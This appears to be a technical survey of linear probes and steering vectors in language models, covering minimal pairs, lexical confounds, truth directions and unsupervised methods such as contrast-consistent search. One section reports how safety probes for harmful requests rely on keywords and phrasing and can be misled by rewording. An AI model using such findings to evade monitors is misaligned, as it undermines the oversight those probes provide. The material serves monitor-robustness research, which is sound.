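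The two directions differed much more when Marks and Tegmark added them to activations. They prompted the model to label sentences about Spanish words as true or false, then shifted the activations at the end of each sentence along each direction. An effect of 0 means the answer didn't change, and 1 means the model labeled false sentences true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. In the table below, the number before each slash is the effect of shifting false sentences toward true, and the number after it is the effect of shifting true sentences toward false.

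| Model and training sentences | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13B, cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 |
| 13B, cities with and without "not" | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| 70B, cities | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| 70B, cities with and without "not" | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |

The advantage was large in the smaller model and much less consistent in the larger one. Part of it may also come from the size of the step. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's step to move the average false sentence to that probe's score for the average true one. For the mean difference, that step is $\delta$. For any other direction, the step is shorter, with the length of $\delta$ times the cosine between the two. A logistic regression direction with a cosine of 0.1 would get a step a tenth as long.

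A strong effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. The mean difference between texts with likely and unlikely endings had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, although it made a poor truth probe. Truth and text probability are closely correlated in the Spanish-word sentences, which may explain this, but Marks and Tegmark didn't resolve the question.

### Comparisons on newer models

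Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, handled unequal pushes by comparing directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the change in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences. They computed $w_\lambda$ for 13 values of $\lambda$, plus the mean difference, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The target properties were the truth of answers to questions and the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews.

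Detection was best when $\lambda$ was roughly one to three times the average variance of an entry, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truth, the direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance changed the model's preference between answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

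Sadeghi and Becker could predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of the push along $\delta$ has an effect. The directions at the probing end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with $\delta$, and they could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly before reaching the limit on side effects. The results were less clear for sentiment. An intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the probe and the steering prompt used the same text.

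This is good evidence that the mean difference alone is a weak detector when texts come from many contexts, as the calculation with context and noise predicts. But it doesn't test robustness. The training and test texts for each property came from the same dataset, so the correlations that the correction uses were the same in both. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test their truth directions on other data.

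The gap was also large in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which studied conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user's request, such as when one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose. The probes used Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. The table gives each method's score at its best layer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

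| Method | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Difference-in-means | 0.81 |
| Difference-in-means with covariance correction | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 |
| Classifier that sees only the type of conflict, prompt styles and order | 0.80 |

In the last row, the mean difference barely beats a classifier that never sees the activations. This is probably because the model follows the system prompt more often in some kinds of conflict than in others. The mean difference then includes the type of conflict, just as it included topic in the toy model. Minimal pairs would balance the types of conflict, so we can't use the gap between 0.81 and 0.97 to estimate the gap on well-matched pairs.

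The directions had little in common. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between the mean difference and its corrected version was 0.022, close to the value expected for random vectors with 4,096 entries. The cosine between the corrected direction and the logistic regression direction was only 0.296, although in theory they should agree given enough normally distributed data. With thousands of dimensions and a limited sample, the choice of penalty and the estimate of the covariance evidently have a large effect on the direction found.

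Balp-Straffon and colleagues also steered the model on four of the conflicts. Adding the corrected direction barely raised the share of usable responses that followed the system prompt, from 13.2% to 15.6%. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. High separability therefore doesn't make a direction good for steering. But the study didn't steer with the plain mean difference, so it provides no evidence that this would have worked better. The success of the averaged probes is also a reason not to dismiss logistic regression.

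The mean difference also doesn't always change behaviour in the expected way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), the mean difference between questions about invented and real entities separated the two kinds perfectly in Gemma 2-2B. If treating an entity as invented were enough to trigger a refusal, adding this difference should have made the model refuse more often. Instead, the model refused less often and made up more answers. The mean difference had a cosine of −0.06 with a refusal direction that Galeone and colleagues built from the model's output weights. They suspect that the mean difference captured differences in prompt structure. Whether the model refuses may depend on something other than the direction that separates the questions.

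## When the direction encodes the edited word

The choice between a mean difference and a classifier doesn't matter if the edited word and the target property change together in every pair. Suppose someone makes sentiment pairs from a hundred templates by always swapping "wonderful" for "awful", as in "The soup was wonderful" and "The soup was awful". In the additive model, every within-pair difference is $t + r$ plus noise, where $t$ is the effect of sentiment and $r$ is the lexical residue, the difference between the identities of the two words.

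Every pair contains $t$ and $r$ in the same proportion, so the data can't separate them. For any vector $v$,

$$t + r = (t + v) + (r - v),$$

so the differences would look the same if they were all sentiment, all word identity or any mixture of the two.

Averaging over more word pairs shrinks the residue, which adding templates doesn't do. The pair "delicious" and "disgusting" has a different residue from "brilliant" and "dull", but $t$ is the same for both. Suppose $t$ has length 1 and each word pair has a residue of length 3, at right angles to $t$ and to the other residues. In the average over $K$ word pairs, $t$ still has length 1, while the residue has length $3/\sqrt{K}$.

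| Word pairs | Length of the average residue | Cosine between the mean difference and $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.96 |

Using many different word pairs averages out what is peculiar to each word, but not what the words on one side have in common. "Wonderful", "delicious" and "brilliant" are all words of praise, even in "The soup was not wonderful". A probe trained on a thousand such pairs could still detect words of praise instead of favourable opinions. Separating the two requires some unfavourable texts that contain words of praise.

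### Word counts as an audit

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out when edits remove correlations between words and labels. They start from the strict standard that no single word should carry any information about the label. A competent reader doesn't conclude from "amazing" alone that a film review is positive, because the word may be negated or sarcastic. In a task with two labels, the texts containing any given word should therefore be split evenly between the labels.

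People who write examples break this standard without noticing. Gardner and colleagues model their bias as rejection: a writer who thinks of a negative text containing "amazing" discards it with probability $q$ and thinks of another. The share of texts with "amazing" that are positive then rises from ½ to

$$\frac{1}{2-q}.$$

If the writer discards one in three, the share is 60%. Collecting more texts from the same writer leaves it at 60% and makes the bias easier to detect. By the paper's test, at a 1% significance level, a word that occurs in 100 texts is suspicious if more than about 62% of them have the same label. For a word in 10,000 texts, 51.2% is enough. (Testing a whole vocabulary requires a stricter level, since some words will exceed these limits by chance.)

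Whether editing removes the bias depends on how often an edit changes the label and how often it adds or removes a given word. If label changes and word changes are independent of each other and of the words, Gardner and colleagues prove that the edited texts are unbiased only if the originals already were, every edit flips the presence of every word, or edits change the label half the time. The second condition is unrealistic for language. The third works because the new label is then equally likely to be either one, whatever words the edit left in place.

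Two existing sets of edited texts fit this result. In a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the median label-change rate across words was 43%, and almost all detectable correlations between words and labels disappeared after editing. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals. Gardner and colleagues stress that human editors can't really satisfy the independence assumptions, and they treat the theorem as a guideline.

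Minimal pairs resemble the film reviews in that every edit changes the label, but the theorem applies only to the edited texts, whereas a probe trained on pairs is trained on both members. Any word that the edit leaves unchanged occurs once with each label, so its correlation with the label is exactly zero. Only the edited words can correlate with the label. Auditing a set of pairs therefore only requires counting, for each edited word, the positive and negative members that contain it. In the hundred templates, the count for "wonderful" would be 100 positive and 0 negative.

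### A copied digit at the end of the prompt

One possible way to avoid lexical residue is to read the activation at a later token that both texts share. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested how much of a single changed token remains there. The experiments used two ordinary Qwen2.5 language models and two "looped" Ouro models, which pass each text through the same layers up to four times. Each prompt contained four solved school arithmetic problems, a new problem and the word "Answer:", and the probes read the last token.

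Merin took 77 questions and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Doing the same with a second number in some of the questions brought the total to 137 families of ten. Merin subtracted each family's mean activation from its members' activations, trained a probe on the results to identify the digit, and tested it on questions from templates not used in training. For comparison, Merin trained the same kind of probe on the original activations. Chance accuracy is 0.10, and the ranges cover different layers or loops.

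| Model | Family-centred probe | Single-prompt probe | Single-prompt probe, 5,249 training questions | Single-prompt probe, 45,249 training questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The last two columns come from a separate experiment with one prompt per question and 1,000 held-out questions. They show the best result across layers and probe types. The 0.52 came from Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, and no other layer of that model exceeded 0.29. Family-centred probes scored 0.79 to 0.96 at reading the digit in a sample of the same test questions. The last doubling of the training data added less than 0.01 on these questions, but 0.014 to 0.018 on questions from the source of most of the added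 data. Merin therefore doesn't claim that a single prompt can never reveal the digit.

A probe can identify the edited token even when that token is irrelevant to the problem. Merin tested this in Ouro-1.4B by inserting a sentence about a nearby park with 43 benches and varying either the last digit of that number or the colour of the benches. The family-centred probe identified the digit at 0.96 to 1.00 and the colour at 0.99 to 1.00. Changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of families, so the probe was almost certainly reading a copy of the input rather than an early form of the answer. A probe trained on relevant numbers also read the irrelevant ones, at 0.78 to 0.97, so the model stores both in much the same way.

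The single-prompt probe fails because the trace is small. The spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions, and questions also vary a lot along the directions that encode the digit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, swapping in one of ten random words instead of a digit left a larger trace, and even the single-prompt probe could read it at 0.24 to 0.74. Most minimal pairs swap whole words, so their trace is probably easier to read than a digit's.

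For the same reason, the family-centred result shows that the digit is present but doesn't provide a way to classify a new prompt. The new prompt's context is unknown, and its effect varies far more than the digit's. Finding the family mean to subtract requires the other nine versions of the prompt, and anyone who can write those already knows which digit the prompt contains. Subtracting a single version with a known digit also worked fairly well (0.65 to 0.90), but that still requires a second version of the prompt.

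If held-out pairs reuse the edited words from training, a probe can rank them correctly at a shared final token by reading the edited word, since even the colour of a park bench is readable from that token. These results therefore weaken the common argument that a pair-trained probe must have found the property if it ranks held-out pairs correctly there.

### Truth and polarity

Residue can also come from what the training sentences leave out. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied why probes trained on affirmative sentences tend to fail on sentences with "not". They modelled the activation of a statement on a given topic as

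$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ is the polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

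In affirmative sentences, the true-minus-false difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so pairs without "not" always contain both directions in the same proportion, just as the sentiment pairs contained both $t$ and $r$. In negated sentences, the difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$. A probe along $t_G + t_P$ therefore separates true from false negated sentences by an amount proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

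If the two vectors are equally long, the probe is at chance on average. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions. Bürger and colleagues fitted them by least squares to LLaMA3-8B's activations on six topics, holding out one topic at a time for testing. On the held-out topics, $t_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while $t_P$'s was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. When they removed both directions from the activations, another direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic evidently has its own features that correlate with truth, so they recommend using the same number of statements from each topic.

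The relative length of the two vectors depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative city sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated. This matches the formula and explains why a layer 4 probe that does well on affirmative sentences can be wrong about every negated one.

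Whether a probe transfers to negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so the result for the largest model doesn't show that negated training sentences are unnecessary.

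### Answers and label words

Pairs that end in opposite answers all contrast the same two words. When the true answer is "Yes", the true member contains "Yes" and the word residue is $+r$. When the true answer is "No", it is $-r$. If a share $q$ of the questions has the answer "Yes", the average residue is

$$q\,r - (1-q)\,r = (2q - 1)\,r.$$

The edited word's contribution to the direction vanishes when half the answers are "Yes" ($q = 0.5$), and 40% of it remains when 70% are "Yes". The same holds for multiple-choice letters, so researchers should shuffle which letter marks the correct option.

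Shuffling doesn't help if the model's behaviour determines which examples go into which class. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes such a case, which it calls the label-outcome confound. The models studied had to label a conclusion as an entailment or a contradiction, and most almost never answered "contradiction". On contradiction problems, every success was an answer of "contradiction" and every failure an answer of "entailment". A vector built from successes minus failures is therefore bound to contain the difference between the two labels, whether or not it also represents better reasoning.

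Adding the vector to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's activations appeared to fix the problem, since accuracy on contradictions rose to 100%. But when Yuan and Vlachos added it on entailment problems that the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called many entailments contradictions. Using the first principal component instead of the mean difference gave a similar drop, to 44.2%. The training and test problems shared no names or relation words, but this didn't help because the leak was in the answer, not the question.

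This evidence is about steering, but a probe along the same direction would have a similar flaw, since it could detect which label the model is about to give. Yuan and Vlachos suggest three countermeasures: balancing successes and failures within each label, removing the part of the vector along the label words' output vectors, and swapping the labels in the templates.

### Keywords in probes for harmful intent

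Developers use probes to detect malicious requests, which often contain telltale words. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing highly predictive words reduced the AUROC of such probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. Losing the keywords alone should have reduced it only to about 0.5, so the edited requests must have differed from the benign ones in some other way that the probes also detected. The result is good evidence that the probes rely on surface features, but the size of the drop exaggerates their reliance on keywords.

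In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) test whether probes for malicious requests rely on keywords or phrasing. Their probes were over 98% accurate on data like the training data, but a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes labelled 83% to 100% as harmless. Phrasing was therefore a major cue, but so were keywords, since the probes labelled as malicious 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

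Minimal pairs such as "make a bomb" and "make a bread" would remove the phrasing cue, but they would make the word "bomb" a perfect cue. *The Illusion of Intent* therefore uses pairs of benign and malicious requests that share their vocabulary and differ in intent. Training on pairs made probes much more robust on such requests, though only in what the paper calls a preliminary pilot study. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) instead trains the probe to combine evidence from several parts of the text, so that an isolated biological term in professional text isn't enough to cause a false alarm.

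### Crossed swaps

The most reliable remedy for lexical residue is to use every edited word equally often in both classes. Two cities and two countries give four sentences:

| | France | Poland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyon | true | false |
| Warsaw | false | true |

Suppose an activation contains only separate contributions from the two words. Any linear score is then a sum $f(\text{city}) + g(\text{country})$. The scores of the two true sentences add up to

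$$f(\text{Lyon}) + g(\text{France}) + f(\text{Warsaw}) + g(\text{Poland}),$$

and so do the scores of the two false ones, in a different order. The two classes therefore have the same average score, whatever $f$ and $g$ are, and the mean difference contains no word effects. If one true sentence scores above both false ones, the other must score below both. The AUROC within the four sentences is thus always 0.5.

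Accuracy is a less reliable test because, with a suitable threshold, a sum of word effects can still label three of the four sentences correctly. An accuracy of 75% on a crossed set therefore isn't evidence of a truth direction. Merin measures what word effects can achieve on the whole dataset with a "copy ceiling", the accuracy of the same probe on a code that has one entry for each possible value of each input. Any function of a single input is linear in this code, so only accuracy above the ceiling shows that the activation combines the inputs.

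However, a probe can respond to a combination of two words without detecting whether the sentence is true. Merin read Qwen2.5-7B's activations just before the model wrote the result of an addition or subtraction. A probe could read four arbitrary functions of the two digits at 0.99 to 1.00, about as well as their sum and difference. A probe trained on crossed city sentences might likewise memorize which combinations are labeled "true". It might also detect that Lyon and France often occur together, which crossing the words doesn't prevent. Testing on new cities and countries reveals memorization, and adding negated sentences, as in the factorial design described earlier, reveals reliance on co-occurrence.

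Crossing also works for sentiment if another part of the sentence can reverse the effect of the word. "The soup was wonderful" and "The soup was never awful" are favourable, while "The soup was awful" and "The soup was never wonderful" are not. But the negation makes the sentences less natural, and "never awful" is weaker praise than "wonderful".

### Unseen words and embedding baselines

If crossing isn't possible, one can at least test the probe on words that were absent from training. A direction that encodes the difference between "wonderful" and "awful" need not separate "tasty" from "stale". But a probe that detects words of praise would also pass this test, so the test rules out memorization of specific words but not reliance on features the words share.

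A baseline probe on the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model starts from, covers both. One averages these vectors over each text and trains the same kind of probe on the averages, with the same training and test split. Embeddings of similar words tend to be similar, so this baseline can recognize a word of praise that was not in its training data. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the pairs provide no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the words. The GloVe baseline that He and colleagues used for grammar works the same way but uses word vectors from outside the model.

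In favourable cases, probes clearly outperform text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to read which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes correctly identified the property that the wording was meant to disguise 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short phrases or sentence embeddings. This is evidence that the probes use information these baselines don't, though a stronger text classifier might close part of the gap.

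Choosing a deeper layer doesn't replace such checks, because a layer can still place sentences by their wording even when the words are hard to recover from its activations. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover each token's input embedding from its activation in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Recovery was easy in early layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again later. They also tested whether a sentence's activation was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. The similarly worded sentence was closer most often in the same middle layers, and this error occurred at every depth.

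### Projecting out the word

The last option is to remove the word's direction from the activations before fitting the probe. For a unit vector $\hat u$ along that direction, the projection is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u.$$

The difficulty is finding $\hat u$, which has to come from sentences in which the word changes but the property doesn't, such as "My sister is reading about France" and "My sister is reading about Poland". If it came from the training pairs, removing it would remove the target property along with the word.

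Even a well-estimated $\hat u$ may overlap with the target direction. If $t = (2, 0)$ and $\hat u = (0.6, 0.8)$, projecting out $\hat u$ turns $t$ into (1.28, −0.96), which is 20% shorter and has a cosine of 0.8 with the original. The overlap is probably small for country names and truth. It could be large for "wonderful" and sentiment, because praise is part of the word's meaning, and removing the word would then remove much of the sentiment signal the probe needs.

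The projection can also remove too little. The average activations for the ten digits in Merin's families can span up to nine dimensions, so deleting one direction would leave most of the digit's identity in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. After a projection, one should therefore train a new probe for the edited word and check that it fails.

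How much of the target direction remains after the projection is also worth measuring. Merin did this before intervening on values that a model had supposedly computed from its input. In questions about the capital of a given city's country, the value was the country, and 99% of its directions remained after projecting out the city's name. For an intermediate result in arithmetic, only 35% to 54% remained after projecting out the copied digit and the final answer, and Merin concluded that interventions along the remainder gave little evidence either way.

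## Learning from pairs without labels, and testing whether a pair set isolates one property

Every method described so far needs labels that record which member of each pair is positive. When the property is truth, this restricts the training data to questions people can already answer. Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

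### Contrast-consistent search

The method reads the activations at the final "Yes" and "No" of each contrast pair. In the additive model, the two activations for question $i$ are

$$h_i^{Y} = c_i + \tfrac12 r + \tfrac12 s_i t, \qquad h_i^{N} = c_i - \tfrac12 r - \tfrac12 s_i t.$$

Here $c_i$ is the effect of the question, $r$ is the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", and $t$ is the truth direction. The sign $s_i$ is +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The aim is to find $t$ without knowing any of the signs.

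Burns and colleagues first remove $r$ by subtracting the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No". If half the right answers are "Yes", this changes the within-pair difference from $r + s_i t$ to $s_i t$. If all of them are "Yes", the subtraction removes $t$ along with $r$. When a share $q$ of the right answers is "Yes", the variance left along $t$ is $4q(1-q)$ times its value in a balanced set, or about 4% of it when $q$ is 0.99.

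The second step fits a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, $p_i^Y$ or $p_i^N$. The loss for a pair has two terms:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p_i^Y - (1 - p_i^N)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p_i^Y,\, p_i^N)^2.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, which the confidence term penalizes.

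| $p^Y$ | $p^N$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

After training, the probe's prediction is "Yes" if the average of $p^Y$ and $1 - p^N$ is above 0.5. But the loss is the same for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 as for 0.1 and 0.9, so a probe that detects falsehood fits as well as one that detects truth. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and kept the better one. This uses labels, but only to choose between two options. They suggest that conjunctions could determine which reading is correct without labels, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

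Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five older models, including T5 and GPT-J. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of contrast-consistent search (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

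### How much the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, taking the first principal component of the within-pair differences after subtracting the means separately. Subtracting the mean removes the target from labelled pairs, but not here, because $t$ has a positive sign in some differences and a negative sign in others, so it can dominate the variance. This variant averaged 70.1%, about one point less than the full method.

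Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, relay the resulting argument that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and the consistency loss adds little. They also found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

A line of algebra makes the agreement less surprising. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of the two centred activations along some direction. The variance of their difference is

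$$\overline{(a-b)^2} = \overline{a^2} + \overline{b^2} - 2\,\overline{ab}.$$

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the first two terms are large when the scores are extreme, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The principal component therefore rewards roughly the same properties as the loss.

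Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn on five datasets where the full method works well in Llama-2-7B. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. It was still only 58% to 77% when they replaced the confidence term with other ways of ruling out the trivial 0.5 solution. They found that the confidence term also pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Without it, the probe can settle on a direction in which they vary little, so that every probability is close to 0.5 and the two members of a pair are consistent only because both scores are close to zero.

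### Banana and shed

If the method mainly finds directions with high variance, there's no guarantee that it finds truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss doesn't guarantee this either. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, there is a probe that gives 1 to the "Yes" completion and 0 to the "No" completion when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its two probabilities always add up to one and are fully confident, so its loss is zero. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to compute the property from the activations, and training may not find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

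In one experiment, researchers made pairs from film reviews, with one text in each pair ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then added "Banana" to the end of half the pairs and "Shed" to the end of the other half. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. The principal component instead separated the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs, and contrast-consistent search separated them perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points.

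It's odd at first that the word mattered, because both members of a pair contain the same one and it should cancel. Laurito and colleagues explain this by interaction. Suppose the difference between the two answers is $r_B$ before "Banana" and $r_S$ before "Shed". Subtracting the overall means removes only the average of the two, which leaves

$$s_i t \pm \tfrac12 (r_B - r_S).$$

If $t$ has length 1, and $r_B - r_S$ is perpendicular to $t$ and has length 4, the distractor has four times the variance of truth, so the principal component points along the distractor direction.

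Another experiment used a more realistic distractor, inserting either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may represent only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end, rather than an opinion. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies. Nearly half the contrast-consistent probes gave her wrong answers on companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right ones. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the information, and the unsupervised methods failed because they lacked labels.

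Farquhar and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth and argue that consistency alone can't identify truth. For example, the property "most people believe this" also tends to change from yes to no when a statement is negated. One reply is that a model has only a few such truth-like features, so someone could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many different groups.

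### Clustering the pairs first

Laurito and colleagues offer a partial repair. In the additive model, averaging a pair's two activations cancels both $r$ and $t$ and leaves only $c_i$. They therefore run a clustering algorithm on these averages, which can separate the banana pairs from the shed pairs without sorting them by truth. They then subtract the "Yes" and "No" means within each cluster, which removes $r_B$ from one cluster and $r_S$ from the other. (They also rescale each cluster to unit variance.)

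The table gives accuracy on film reviews in Mistral-7B. Logistic regression trained on labels scored 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary means | Cluster means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random word | Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random word | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 |
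| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Laurito and colleagues also found the distractors generally weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and couldn't reproduce the experiment about companies on any of three models. How badly a distractor interferes evidently depends on the model.

Clustering didn't make accuracy less dependent on the wording of the prompt. On a set of tricky claims, contrast-consistent search was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt introduced a careful professor, and using cluster means changed neither figure by more than a point. Clustering also can't remove a second property that differs between the two members of a pair, because that property cancels in the average just as truth does. Finding such a property requires looking at the differences between the members.

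### Sums, differences and an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem start with the sum and the difference of each pair's centred activations. The sum contains what the two members share, and the difference contains what changes between them. Along a direction that tracks a property that flips within each pair, the sums should be close to zero and the differences large. Both also depend on how much the activations vary overall, so Schouten and Bloem compare them with that variation.

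For a direction $w$ of length 1, take the average squared difference and subtract the average squares of the individual scores:

$$\lambda(w) = \overline{(a-b)^2} - \overline{a^2} - \overline{b^2} = -2\,\overline{ab}.$$

Starting from the sums gives the same quantity with the opposite sign, so both starting points rank directions the same way. Some invented scores show how this quantity behaves.

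| Scores of the two members along the direction | Squared sum | Squared difference | $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always opposite: 2 and −2, or −2 and 2 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Always the same: both 3 or both −3 | 36 | 0 | −18 |
| Unrelated: each is 4 or −4 at random | 32 | 32 | 0 |

Using the principal component can go wrong, as the last row shows. The third direction would rank above the first, because 32 is more than 16, although nothing flips consistently along the third.

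The direction with the largest $\lambda$ is the first eigenvector of the matrix

$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \Big( h_i^{Y} {h_i^{N}}^{\top} + h_i^{N} {h_i^{Y}}^{\top} \Big),$$

where the activations are centred, and its $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The second eigenvector has the largest $\lambda$ among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The solution is exact, so it doesn't depend on a random starting point. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had earlier found contrast-consistent search unstable and proposed looking for a plane in which the two activations are mirror images. With squared distances, that method also leads to the first eigenvector.

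Schouten and Bloem tested the eigenvector on nine datasets in Llama-2-7B. Where contrast-consistent search gave stable results, the eigenvector matched it almost exactly. The gap between the eigenvector and the principal component was wider when they read the activation at the full stop after the answer.

| Dataset | Principal component | First eigenvector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number comparisons | 56% | 93% |
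| Cities | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% |

The differences did contain truth in these cases, but further down the list. For cities, the second principal component was 97% accurate.

The eigenproblem doesn't separate the best divider between two classes from the step that leads from one class to the other. Schouten and Bloem had hoped to get one of these from the sums and the other from the differences, but both give the same vectors.

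### Reading the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues also provide a test of whether the pairs isolate one property. If only one property flips, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. If several are large, the members of the pairs differ in several ways. For Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly the largest, while for a set of image captions, the eigenvalues declined gradually. In general, they were more spread out on the datasets where the accuracy of contrast-consistent search depended on its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem judge the spread from a plot of the ten largest eigenvalues and give no cutoff.

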